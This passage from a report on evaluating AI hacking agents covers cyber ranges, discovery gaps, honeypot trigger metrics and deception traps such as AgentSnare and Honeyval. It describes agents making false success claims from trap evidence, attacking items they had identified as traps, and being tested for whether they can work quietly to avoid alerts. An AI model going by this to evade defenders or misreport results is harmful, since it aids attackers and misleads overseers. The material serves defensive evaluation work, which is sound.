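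Smaller budgets can still be useful for comparing models over time. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some of its shorter tasks because, without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer estimate the length of task at which they start to fail. The limit understates what models can do, so the results can be misleading for judging the risk from a well-funded attacker.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because more runs reach the objective, then rises once the extra money only prolongs runs that still fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is therefore a sensible limit.

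Stopping a run early could leave out the part of the attack that triggers the most warnings, because a stuck agent may start trying everything it can. It would be better to record warnings and progress at several points, for example after every 10 million tokens.

### A two-by-two test of noise

An evaluator could separate the effects of an agent's knowledge and its incentives by varying whether the instructions include a general warning that some systems may be traps and whether they include a penalty for each alert. The four combinations are below, with invented trigger counts to show how to read the results.

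| Condition | Warning about traps | Penalty for alerts | Average triggers per run (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | 6 |
| Warning only | Yes | No | 5 |
| Penalty only | No | Yes | 4 |
| Warning and penalty | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Baseline and warning only | Whether knowing about traps helps when triggering one costs nothing but time |
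| Baseline and penalty only | Whether the agent becomes more careful when alerts cost points |
| Penalty only and both | What the warning adds when the agent already has a reason to be careful |
| Warning only and both | Whether a penalty makes the agent act on what it knows about traps |

In the invented results, the warning prevents one honeypot trigger per run when triggers carry no penalty (6 − 5) and three when they do (4 − 1). The difference of two is the interaction, the extra effect of combining the instructions. It would suggest that the agent could recognise many of the traps but didn't try to avoid them until it was penalised for triggering them.

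The evaluator should edit the AgentCyberRange prompt before using it as the baseline, removing phrases such as "Iterate aggressively" and the mention of decoys from all four versions. Such phrases would conflict with the penalty, and mentioning decoys would give every agent part of the warning. Every network also needs honeypots, because trigger counts would be meaningless in a network without them. The tools, harness, budget and defences should stay the same.

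The prompt has to state the penalty because an agent can't adjust to a scoring rule it hasn't been given. If the penalty is so large that one alert cancels the points for five hosts, the agent may score highest by stopping at the entry point. The evaluator should therefore report hosts taken over, honeypot triggers and alerts separately, as well as the final score.

Testing one agent under four conditions in all eight AgentCyberRange networks, with three runs per condition in each network, would take 96 runs (calculation: 4 × 8 × 3). At GPT-5.5's average of 85 minutes per run, they would take 136 hours in sequence, or less in parallel. They would use about 3.6 billion tokens (calculation: 96 × 37.36 million). If more careful agents used the full two hours per run, the total time would rise to 192 hours (calculation: 96 × 2), and a longer limit would add more.

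Another 24 runs with the original prompt would take 34 hours (calculation) and show how much its aggressive wording contributed to the reported noise. It seems worth spending that time to learn whether the noise came mainly from the agents or from their instructions.

Asking an agent to avoid alerts might cause more safety refusals, and warning it about traps might make it suspect that it is in a test. The evaluator should check for both side effects before comparing the conditions.

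If the agent triggered far fewer warnings under the penalty but took over as many hosts as before, the original results would have understated how quietly it could work. If warnings hardly changed, the agent might be unable to work quietly or might have ignored the penalty. Its record of commands could help distinguish the two, for example by showing whether it tried a quieter method and failed.

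## Measuring the attack surfaces an agent misses

An agent that doesn't report a flaw may never have opened the vulnerable page, or it may have exploited the flaw and left it out of its report. Both count as misses, although the agent that exploited the flaw is more dangerous. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to work out at which stage of the search each miss happened.

### Four ways to miss a flaw

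At the wholesale company, an agent could miss the flaw on the export page at any of four stages:

| Stage | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached | The agent never logged in, or never opened a past order | The code behind the export page never ran |
| Reached but not tested | The agent exported an invoice normally and moved on | The page received only ordinary input |
| Tested but not exploited | The agent tried an attack that failed | The page received attack input, but the canary string never left the database |
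| Exploited but not reported | The agent retrieved the canary string but submitted no finding | The string is in the server's reply but not in the agent's report |

No single log covers all four stages. A web server's access log lists the addresses an agent requested, but an entry doesn't prove that the agent reached the page. If an agent guesses the export page's address without logging in, the log will record the request even though the server only sent the agent back to the login page.

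Code coverage, a record of which lines of a program ran, is more reliable. In *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) collected it from the servers of nine web applications to compare automated scanners. For one application, they had to measure coverage line by line because all its code is in a single file.

Access logs also tend to leave out what a visitor typed into a form, so the evaluator needs a full copy of the requests and replies to tell ordinary use from an attack. CAGE's record of the agent's commands can't replace this copy, because one command may send many requests.

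Liu and colleagues attribute most failures on the web tasks to too little exploration, but they don't give a count for each stage. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, did count. They read the records of 360 runs by older agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and sorted the 291 failures into five stages:

| Stage at which the run mainly failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
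| Finding the target and its services | 6.2% |
| Confirming the vulnerable page or service | 39.2% |
| Meeting the conditions for an attack, such as logging in | 15.8% |
| Triggering the flaw | 35.1% |
| Collecting and checking the proof | 3.8% |

These agents had the flaw's public identifier, so they knew what to look for, but many still went to the wrong page. One mistook the application for a different product and spent its run looking for pages that didn't exist.

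An agent that attacks the wrong page will also fail to trigger the flaw, so the researchers labelled each run only by its main obstacle. Two of them labelled runs independently and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages may not hold for current models, but the method would work just as well on them.

### Hint levels

Sorting hundreds of runs by hand is slow. A faster way to estimate how much discovery matters is to repeat a task, give the agent more information, and see how much the success rate rises. Similarly, in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) tested eleven web scanners under three settings, each with more human help than the last.

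AgentCyberRange has three hint levels, which mean different things in its two parts:

| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also the address of each vulnerable page | Also a map of the network's sections and the hosts that connect them |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or the location of a leaked password |

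The table below gives the share of the 110 web flaws that each system exploited, averaged over three runs. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

| System | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Discovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.06% | 32.12% | 33.03% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.55% | 20.61% | 23.94% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.42% | 21.52% | 20.00% | 42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.18% | 14.85% | 14.85% | 45% |
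| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.18% | 14.55% | 20.61% | 44% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.03% | 12.12% | 10.00% | 75% |

GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different flaws (28%) across its three runs at Level 0, including some in each run that it missed in the others.

These results are for models from spring 2026, and such figures go out of date quickly. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on the company's hardest short tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. OpenAI's newer models have since solved AISI's hardest range, so they might also miss far fewer of these flaws.

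### The discovery gap

The discovery gap is the share of success an agent loses when it has to find the vulnerable pages itself:

discovery gap = 1 − (Level 0 success ÷ Level 1 success)

The gap is 50% for GPT-5.5 (1 − 16.06/32.12), which exploited twice as many flaws when it knew which pages to attack. It is 29% for Opus 4.7 (1 − 14.55/20.61) and 75% for Kimi 2.6 (1 − 3.03/12.12).

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that an agent explores well. Opus did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 at Level 0, and its gap is smaller because the hints added 6 percentage points to its success rate, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5.

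Kimi's gap is less certain than the others because it is based on few successes. Over three runs, Kimi succeeded 10 times at Level 0 and 40 times at Level 1 (calculated from average rates of 3.03% and 12.12%, with 330 attempts at each level). Five more successes at Level 0 would have reduced Kimi's gap from 75% to 62.5%, but GPT-5.5's only from 50% to 45%.

The gap also doesn't count the flaws that an agent missed at both levels. GPT-5.5 missed 84% of the flaws at Level 0 and 68% when it had the address of every vulnerable page. Having the addresses cut its misses by about a fifth (16.06/83.94 = 19%).

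This makes it hard to fully accept Liu and colleagues' conclusion that poor exploration was the main cause of failure. Poor exploration may well have been the first obstacle, but most of the missed flaws also had a second, which could have been the step budget. An application has about seven flaws on average, so an agent has about 20 of its 150 steps for each (calculation).

Hints also free up steps for attacks, so the gap doesn't only measure discovery. GPT-5.5 used 14.8 million tokens per application at Level 0 and 13.8 million at Level 1, so it probably used most of the tokens it saved for further testing. An evaluator could measure this effect by adding Level 0 runs with a much larger budget. If success rose close to the Level 1 rate, the agent was able to find the pages but had run out of steps in the original runs.

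The Level 1 hints are a numbered list of vulnerable pages, so an agent also knows how many flaws to look for and has a good reason not to give up on any of them. But it still has to find the vulnerable parameter on each page, and the gap doesn't include that part of discovery.

Knowing the type of flaw made less difference for most systems. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 gained less than one point over Level 1, and Qwen and Kimi did slightly worse, but DeepSeek gained six points.

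Liu and colleagues write that giving agents the addresses of vulnerable pages raised success by as much as 21.81 percentage points, which is inconsistent with their detailed results. In those results, the largest increase from Level 0 to Level 1 is 16.06 points for the average of three runs and 19.09 points for the three runs combined, both for GPT-5.5. The detailed results match the rates in the paper's abstract, so they are safer to use.

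### Giving the answer only after a miss

Comparing hint levels means comparing separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent would have exploited a particular flaw if it had found it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. They asked agents to identify a known flaw. If an agent failed, they gave it the flaw's public identifier and let it continue.

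The paper's main comparison, between finding about 50% of flaws and exploiting up to 90%, exaggerates the difference because the agent that reached 90%, Hexstrike-AI, had a library of example attacks and the agents at about 50% did not. Hexstrike-AI also identified 90% of the flaws with the library, but without it identified 54% and exploited 66%.

Without the library, five agents attempted 50 flaws each and failed to identify the flaw in 116 of the 250 attempts (calculation). In 51 cases, an agent failed to identify a flaw but exploited it once it had the answer. A test that scored only the complete attack would have hidden the ability to exploit these flaws.

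Assuming that all 51 cases come from those 250 attempts, the agents exploited 44% of the flaws they had failed to identify and 68% of those they had identified (calculated as 51/116 and 91/134). The flaws that were harder to find were apparently also harder to exploit. An evaluator who assumed that agents exploit both kinds equally often would overestimate how much agents would gain from finding more flaws.

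### Depth, and what web scanners missed before

Liu and colleagues also recorded each flaw's depth, the number of interactions needed to get from the start page to the vulnerable one. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws at depth two but only 11% at depth six. If its detection rate fell by the same proportion with each extra interaction, that proportion would be about a quarter (calculation: (11/35)^(1/4) ≈ 0.75).

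One would expect this pattern from an agent that explores poorly, but deep flaws may also be harder to exploit. Plotting the same curve at Level 1, where the agent has the addresses, would help separate these explanations. If the curve is much flatter there, most of the difficulty is in finding the pages.

Olsson and colleagues measure depth as the number of interactions on the shortest known route from the state in which the scanner starts. They point out that the number of actions a scanner has taken is a poor measure, because logging in and out repeatedly would make it appear to go deeper. At the wholesale company, the export page is three interactions deep for an agent with a customer account (log in, open an order, export it) and four for one that has to register first.

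Web scanners missed attack surfaces long before AI agents did. Doupé and colleagues built a photo-sharing site with 16 flaws and several obstacles to exploration, including a calendar with an endless series of pages. They observed that a scanner might miss a flaw because its attacks are weak, but will certainly miss one it can't reach. Two years later, the scanner in *Enemy of the State* (2012) tracked how its own actions changed an application, which let it reach more of each application and find more flaws.

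The number of pages a scanner reaches depends heavily on the application. *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) introduced Hoyen, a scanner that uses a language model. On WordPress, Hoyen reached 121 pages, compared with 24 for the commercial scanner Burp Suite and 6 for the academic scanner Black Widow. On the online shop software PrestaShop, however, Hoyen reached only one page, while Burp Suite reached eight.

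The scanner SpiderSapien looks for cues that a human visitor would use, such as a cursor that changes shape over a clickable item, and has a language model fill in forms. On average, it ran at least 46% more of the applications' code than any of six other scanners. But Olsson and colleagues had also listed all 39 relevant states of a small file manager, and the scanners together reached only 16 of them.

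The results also show that one missed action can keep a scanner from reaching a whole area of an application. HotCRP is a system for reviewing conference papers, and some of its pages appear only after someone has submitted a paper. YuraScanner, a scanner in which a language model plans the work, never completed a submission, so it missed many of the pages for assigning reviews.

A scanner that runs more of an application's code doesn't always find more flaws. The other scanners ran thousands of lines that SpiderSapien missed but found few flaws in them, and some of the extra code only handled errors. An evaluator should count how many of the planted vulnerable pages an agent reached, and treat total code coverage as background information.

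AI agents understand a page's text far better than older scanners did, but most agents in AgentCyberRange explored largely by requesting pages one at a time. Only GPT-5.5 visibly used tools for discovering unlisted pages, although the prompt named several. This may be one reason GPT-5.5 did best, but the comparison can't separate the effect of tool use from the other differences between the models.

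### Missed hosts and missed information

In the company networks, agents had to find hosts and passwords as well as pages. The results below are the average share of target hosts each system took over:

| System | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.71% | 32.51% | 46.34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.04% | 10.56% | 30.08% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.02% | 12.98% | 17.88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.20% | 10.56% | 16.24% |
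| GLM-5.1 | 11.37% | 10.56% | 14.66% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.68% | 6.51% | 13.02% |

The Level 1 network map helped very little, and four of the six systems did slightly or clearly worse with it. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent with a map still has to work out which hosts are vulnerable, move between sections and combine several steps. Most of the hosts on the map were off the attack chain. An agent can also discover much of the layout by scanning once it is inside, so the map only saves it some work.

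The drop for Opus is harder to interpret because it may have little to do with the map. Opus used about half as many tokens per network at Level 1 as at Level 0, and Liu and colleagues excluded 12 of its runs because it refused to continue on safety grounds.

Hints about specific weaknesses helped every system. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% at Level 0 to 46.3% at Level 2, so it was about 32% lower without the hints (1 − 31.71/46.34). This drop isn't directly comparable to the model's 50% discovery gap on the web tasks, because the Level 2 network hints reveal both where a weakness is and what it is.

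One failure in a network can also lead to others. If an agent never finds the wholesale company's export page, it can't reach the file server or the database server, so the score will show three missed hosts. Only the web server was a real miss, because the agent never had a chance to attack the other two. The evaluator should report the share of all hosts the agent took over, along with how many hosts it could reach and how many of those it took over.

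Hosts can also contain information that an agent needs later. The clearest example in AgentCyberRange is the company wiki that agents took over but didn't search properly. After taking over the wiki's host, an agent following the planned route still had to log in to the wiki itself to reach the page with the next password.

The host count records the wiki as a success and the next hosts as misses, but it doesn't show why the agent missed them. Page-view and login records would show whether the agent never opened the page with the password, read it without recognising its value, or tried the password in the wrong place. To measure missed information, a builder should log access to every document the attack depends on.

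GPT-5.5 sometimes did find such information. In another network it searched a database, found an administrator's password and used it to take over a host in the next section. Later in the same run it failed to obtain the password for the last host on the route. It could evidently search for passwords but did not do so reliably.

### Valid findings outside the answer key

Besides the previously unknown ComfyUI flaw, agents in AgentCyberRange reported publicly known flaws that were missing from the answer key, because Liu and colleagues had not tried to label every past flaw in each application. They excluded both kinds of flaw from the main score.

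This is sensible, since nobody knows how many unlisted flaws there are, and adding the discoveries to the score without that number could produce a success rate above 100%. But leaving them out entirely would make a capable agent look weaker than it is. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the company's evaluation system found three unknown flaws in real software while the company was expanding the system for other purposes.

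An evaluator has to confirm such findings before counting them, even when counting them separately. In *From Assistant to Agent*, the agents reported 132 successes, but reviewers accepted only 69. Some agents had mistaken an error message for proof, and others had guessed the answer.

Once the evaluator has confirmed a new flaw, they can add it to the answer key for later tests. They can also check old logs to see which other agents reached the same page but missed the flaw.

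Comparing the unlisted flaws that two agents find can also give a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one agent finds 12 and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second agent found half of the first agent's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the unlisted flaws, which suggests a total of 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The true total is probably higher, because both agents are likely to find the same easy flaws.

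### Narrow and broad scope

AgentCyberRange gives an agent one web application at a time, but a real attacker may have to choose among dozens of a company's sites. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint study with the security company Wiz, measured the effect of having to choose. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older than the models tested on AgentCyberRange, on ten websites modelled on real security failures.

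The agents solved nine of the ten challenges when the researchers pointed them at one site at a time. They solved fewer when they received only the domain that hosted all the sites, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved between sites, tried superficial tests and often dropped promising leads, whereas a human tester concentrated on a site once something there looked interesting.

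Irregular doesn't say how many challenges the agents solved with the broad scope, so the drop in their success rate is unknown. They achieved 50% to 60% fewer successes per dollar (1 − 1/2 and 1 − 1/2.5). That is close to GPT-5.5's discovery gap of 50%, but the two figures measure different things. Agents had to find the vulnerable page themselves even with the narrow scope, and with the broad scope they also had to decide which site to spend time on.

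The agents also missed simple things in the narrow tasks. One site had an open folder called "uploads". The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try instead of using standard tools, and whenever a list lacked that word, they missed the folder and moved on to more sophisticated attacks. In the one challenge that no agent solved, the password was in a public code repository, and the agents never looked outside the target site.

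Hints can make an agent miss more. While investigating a real security incident, the researchers gave an agent three folders that an earlier scan had found. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed within those folders and found nothing. A human investigator then scanned with a list almost six times as long and found an exposed administration page in about five minutes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and knew those folders probably held nothing useful. Still, the agent could have widened its search at any time.

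AgentCyberRange's hints can't reveal this problem because they list every flaw in the answer key, so an agent that looks nowhere else loses no points. An evaluator could instead name half of the vulnerable pages and count how many of the others the agent finds. If the agent finds fewer of those unnamed pages than it did at Level 0, the hints have narrowed its search.

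## Measuring the honeypots and decoys an agent triggers

Liu and colleagues counted the web flaws their agents missed, but they gave no counts or rates for triggered honeypots and did not compare the models on this measure. They write only that agents "repeatedly trigger honeypot services", which could describe an agent that logged in to a honeypot in every network or one that tried the same fake login fifty times in a single run.

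They sorted the agents' actions in the networks into seven categories, such as reconnaissance and movement between hosts, but contact with a trap isn't one of them. They also observed that agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, but again gave no figure. Yet in one run they describe in detail, GPT-5.5 examined several exposed services, dismissed the unproductive ones, including an empty data cache, and then attacked the vulnerable one. Without counts, readers can't tell which behaviour was more typical.

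### What to count

An agent can scan a honeypot and move on, or spend half its run trying to break in. A single trigger count would not distinguish these cases, so an evaluator should record several measures. The thresholds below are examples for the wholesale company.

| Measure | Example threshold | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Any connection to the fake payroll server | The agent found the server, perhaps through a routine scan |
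| Sustained engagement | Ten more requests after the first login attempt | The agent treats the server as a worthwhile target |
| Use of a canary credential | The fake administrator password entered on any host | The agent acted on planted information |
| Budget spent on traps | Share of all tool calls aimed at the payroll server | How much the trap cost the agent |
| Recognition | The agent's record calls the server or password a fake | The agent noticed the trap, whether or not it stayed away |

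The specification for this range counts a login attempt or any use of the canary credential as a trigger, but not contact alone. Other researchers use different criteria. In his first experiment, Ghifiardi ended a session once the agent had used the canary credential or made 12 requests to decoys. An agent that stopped after 11 requests without using the credential would not have counted as triggering a decoy.

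*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) sorts suspicious visitors into two levels. A visitor becomes a suspect by sending a request that looks like an attack. The system confirms the visitor as an attacker only if they touch a trap or attack a page that the defenders expected to be targeted. Reporting both levels shows readers how many suspects were never confirmed as attackers.

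*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) also treats first contact as possible reconnaissance. It places a fake web address next to a real, vulnerable one. The fake address returns limited bait at first, then stronger bait if the agent keeps probing and refines its attack. Eventually it asks for the agent's own API key, the secret code that gives the agent access to its language model. An agent that sends the key has clearly acted on the deception.

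This happened in 9 of 48 runs, all with CAI or PentestAgent, two of the eight agents tested. The other six scored zero, but not all for the same reason. Three used models that identified the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused it. A fourth, Strix, ran its attack tools in a sandbox that couldn't reach the key, so it would have scored zero even if its model had fallen for the trap. Before crediting an agent with caution, an evaluator should check that it could have triggered the trap.

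A threshold can also be too strict. In Ghifiardi's later study of 60 sessions, the canary credential detected the agent in 19 of the 20 sessions that included it. In the other session, the agent read the planted document but submitted a credential that the service didn't recognise, possibly because it copied the canary wrongly. A log of who opened the document would have recorded that access, although reading a planted document is weaker evidence than using the credential in it.

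Repeated attempts can also inflate the count. In a test with several agents attacking at once, Ghifiardi's system cut off three agents after they used the canary credential, then refused another 58 requests from them, some of which used the same credential again. Counting every refused request would give a total almost twenty times the number of agents caught. It is better to report how many different traps an agent triggered and give the number of attempts separately.

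The timing of the first trigger matters too. At the wholesale company, a trigger on the payroll server would be far more useful before the agent copied the customer database than afterwards. Ghifiardi's three agents used the canary 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. Tracebit, which sells canaries, has measured how early canaries give warning when leading models attack a live Amazon cloud environment.

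### How many triggers to expect by chance

An agent that picks its targets at random will sometimes hit a honeypot. Suppose a network has 20 hosts, two of which are honeypots, and the agent touches eight hosts. The probability that both honeypots are among the 12 hosts it leaves alone is (12 × 11) / (20 × 19), or about 35%. The agent would therefore touch at least one honeypot in about 65% of runs.

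The chance rises quickly as the agent touches more of the network (calculations):

| Hosts touched at random | Chance of touching at least one of two honeypots |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37% |
| 8 | 65% |
| 12 | 85% |
| 16 | 97% |

A raw trigger rate can therefore make the better agent look more careless. Suppose one agent touches eight hosts per run and hits a honeypot in 60% of runs, while another touches four and hits one in 50%. If they chose hosts at random, the rates would be 65% and 37%. The first agent therefore does slightly better than chance, and the second does worse than chance despite its lower raw rate.

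The calculation should include only the hosts an agent can reach, or an agent stuck in the first section of a network will look cautious. It should also count only deliberate actions such as login attempts, not routine scans.

Ordinary decoy hosts provide a second baseline, which doesn't depend on agents choosing at random. Suppose that six of the same 20 hosts are on the attack chain, two are honeypots and 12 are ordinary decoys such as print servers. Over ten runs in which the agent can reach every host, it has 20 opportunities to attack a honeypot and 120 to attack an ordinary decoy. If it tries to log in on 10 of the honeypot opportunities and 30 of the ordinary decoy ones, the rates are 50% and 25%. The agent is twice as likely to attack a honeypot as an ordinary decoy, so the bait is attracting it. Equal rates would suggest that it attacks whatever it finds.

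The AgentCyberRange networks average 19.5 hosts (156/8), close to the 20 in the example. But the chance baseline for each network also depends on its number of honeypots, which Liu and colleagues haven't published. They could probably supply much of the missing data without new runs by searching the agents' stored commands, although honeypot logs would be more reliable.

Any such rate would describe only the range, since a real company may have a very different share of traps.

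### Budget spent in traps

A trap can be useful without stopping an attack if it uses up the attacker's time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, measure this in two ways:

budget share = tool calls aimed at the trap ÷ all tool calls

retention = later tool calls aimed at the trap ÷ all tool calls after first entering it

Suppose an agent attacks the wholesale company with 100 tool calls. It first enters the fake payroll server on call 40 and aims 30 calls at it overall. Its budget share is 30% (30 of 100 calls), and its retention is 48% (29 of the 60 calls after the first entry). An agent that first entered the same server on call 90 and aimed every remaining call at it would have a budget share of 11% but a retention of 100%. Budget share measures how much of the whole attack went to the trap, and retention measures how well the trap kept the agent there after it first entered.

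An evaluator can also calculate the budget share for ordinary decoy hosts, which would quantify Liu and colleagues' observation that agents waste steps on hosts with nothing to exploit.

AgentSnare is a fake server that expands as an agent explores it. When the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist, a small language model generates one, and the system records it so that later answers stay consistent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSnare on 15 web applications with known flaws, using four attacking models and three runs for each combination of model and flaw. They compared it with Cowrie, a honeypot with a prebuilt fake command line, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to adapt its answers. All three had the same advertised entrance, so the comparison mainly shows what happened after an agent entered.

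The researchers also recorded how often an agent's claim to have finished the task was based on evidence from the trap. The last column shows how many of the 60 model-and-flaw pairs had at least one run, out of three, that exploited the real application.

| Defence | Budget share | Retention | Claims based on trap evidence | Real applications exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 |
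| 13 fixed traps | – | – | – | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 |

The zero is impressive, but only 29 of the 60 pairs could show a benefit, because the attackers failed on the other 31 even without a defence. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 account for 24 of those 29, so the results are much weaker evidence of protection against the other two models, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3, which rarely succeeded even without a defence.

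The share of false claims can also be misleading, because an agent that submits the same false result several times raises the percentage without being any more deceived. Agents made 724 claims in 180 runs against AgentSnare and 294 claims against Cowrie, or about 4.0 and 1.6 per run (calculated from the totals). Counting the runs that contained at least one false claim would avoid this problem.

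The fixed traps show the difference between contact and engagement. Agents ignored six of the 13 because those traps were irrelevant to the attack in progress, tried five but gave up after one or two checks, and passed over the other two because they already had a working attack on the real application. Counting contacts would have made some of these traps look effective, but the 13 traps prevented no exploits.

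It isn't clear how much of AgentSnare's effect came from deception and how much from the limit of 200 tool calls per run. An agent that spends half its calls in a trap has only about 100 left for the real application. Repeating the test with 400 calls would help separate the two. The trap mainly delayed the attackers if they then exploited many of the real applications, but if they still failed, it probably convinced them that they were attacking the right system.

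Of the four models, GPT-5.4 spent the smallest share of its calls in AgentSnare (37.7%) but had the highest share of false claims (96.5%). It apparently accepted what it found there without spending long on it. An evaluator who measured only the share of calls would have judged GPT-5.4 the hardest model to fool.

### Whether the agent noticed

Cordeiro and colleagues showed that agents recognise far more honeypots when prompted to look for them. But agents that recognise a honeypot don't always leave it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Rouxii, the honeypot-aware attacker that Cordeiro and colleagues built. It spent 39.6% of its calls in AgentSnare, slightly more than in its ordinary harness, while its share of false claims fell from 96.5% to 77.6%. The agent seems to have become more careful about its claims without spending a smaller share of its calls in AgentSnare. However, the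 harness changed along with the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

An evaluator measuring how well an agent recognizes honeypots also has to know how often it mistakes a real system for one. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026), a project from ETH Zurich and Google, tests for this with 16 small web applications, including a login service and a shopping cart. Each application has three versions: a honeypot that imitates it, a real version with a flaw, and a real version without the flaw. The agents received the same instructions for all three. They could report a honeypot and leave, or give up if they thought the attack was impossible.

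The agents were competent against the real versions with flaws, with success rates ranging from 59% for a simple agent running Gemini 3 Flash to 99% for Claude Code. The honeypots had nothing real to exploit, so failing against one was little evidence of an agent's ability.

Vero and colleagues also ran a control on the honeypots, sending them ordinary, harmless requests to check that they behaved like the applications they imitated. Depending on which of five language models ran the honeypots, they passed between 71% and 98% of these tests. Without this check, an evaluator might credit an agent with detecting a honeypot when it had only noticed that the application was broken.

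On average, agents recognised honeypots run by language models in 24% of cases. They recognised simple honeypots with fixed answers far more often. In one comparison, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, recognised 33% of honeypots but also mistook 26% of real applications for honeypots, so its recognition rate alone overstates how well it tells the two apart.

Those rates would make its warnings nearly useless in a large network. If it judged 20 hosts, two of them honeypots, at the same rates, it would correctly flag 0.66 honeypots on average (2 × 0.33) and wrongly flag 4.68 real hosts (18 × 0.26). Only about 12% of its warnings would be right (calculation). An evaluator who counted only the honeypots it recognised would miss these false alarms and overestimate its ability to tell honeypots from real hosts.

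Agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the honeypots run by language models and 30.7 to the simple ones. Agents were free to leave when they recognised a honeypot, so these counts partly measure how soon they did so. The longer interactions may still indicate a more convincing trap, and the recognition rates support this to some extent.

Honeyval also shows that the two measures can rise together. Vero and colleagues told some honeypots to convince the attacker that the application couldn't be hacked. Agents then made more requests on average, up from 78.5 to 101.9, but they also recognized the honeypots more often, up from 24% to 45%. That may be a good tradeoff if the aim is to learn about an attacker's methods, but it probably isn't if the aim is to deceive the attacker for as long as possible.

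### Comparing agents with people

*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, reports the largest comparison between AI models and human attackers. It advises companies to plant obvious bait widely. The researchers gave 21 models 174 written questions, each showing something an attacker might see while exploring a system, such as a list of files. The models marked what they would attack and what they thought was a trap. An earlier study had put the same kind of questions to 47 professional security testers.

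| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Traps marked for attack | 78.5% | 37% |
| Real weaknesses correctly identified | 77.6% | 44% |

The models chose more than twice as many traps as the people did, but they also found about 1.8 times as many real weaknesses (calculation). Some of the difference may be because models mark more of everything. Comparing the share of harmless items that each group marked would help test this. The models marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, so they seem to have barely distinguished between the two.

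When a model's reasoning identified something as a trap, the model still marked it for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 identified traps in 98% of cases and marked 73% of them for attack. Llama 4 Maverick identified only 10% and marked 68% for attack.

However, a questionnaire is poor evidence of what an agent would do in a network. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. Marking a suspicious file had no consequences, while opening it in a live attack uses a step and may alert a defender. In AgentTrap, three agents running Claude Opus 4.8 faced the full trap in nine runs and never handed over the key. A mistake had greater consequences for them than for a model filling in a questionnaire, and the bait was different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But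 Opus's questionnaire score would have predicted its behaviour in AgentTrap poorly.

The lack of a budget also limits how far another of the vendor's findings applies. Traps reduced attacks on real weaknesses by 22% in the human study but did not significantly reduce the models' attacks. Prinos and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't rely on traps to distract AI attackers. But a model with unlimited marks can mark both the bait and the real weakness, while an agent with 200 tool calls has to choose, which may be why AgentSnare protected the real applications so well. hrbrmstr adds that the study conflicts with Tracebit's live test, in which a simple warning about decoys sharply reduced the models' success.

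Roh and colleagues found a related gap between recognition and behaviour in actual attacks. Their defence planted fake secrets for the attacker, ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions. ARTEX's final report presented a planted secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks that included traps, or 27% of the 110 valid runs (calculation). Five of those 30 reports also correctly identified another item as a decoy.

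In each of these five cases, ARTEX noticed one trap and believed another, so recording only once per run whether it recognized a trap would misclassify them. Roh and colleagues instead sorted each fake secret they found in the output into one of three groups: ARTEX reported it as genuine, doubted it, or merely displayed it in the output of a command. The last group matters because an agent can display a secret while printing a long file without believing the secret is genuine.

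An evaluator could use the same categories for the canary credential at the wholesale company. The agent's written reasoning may add detail, but an agent can suspect a trap without writing it down. Asking the agent about traps during the run would warn it, so any questions about them should wait until the run ends.

### Runs without traps

A trap may appear to have stopped an attack that would have failed anyway. To check, an evaluator needs otherwise identical runs without traps, and ideally also runs with the real weakness fixed. Ghifiardi's study of 60 sessions included both controls, so he could tell that fixing the leak, not adding the bait, had cut thefts from 20 of 20 sessions to 0 of 20.

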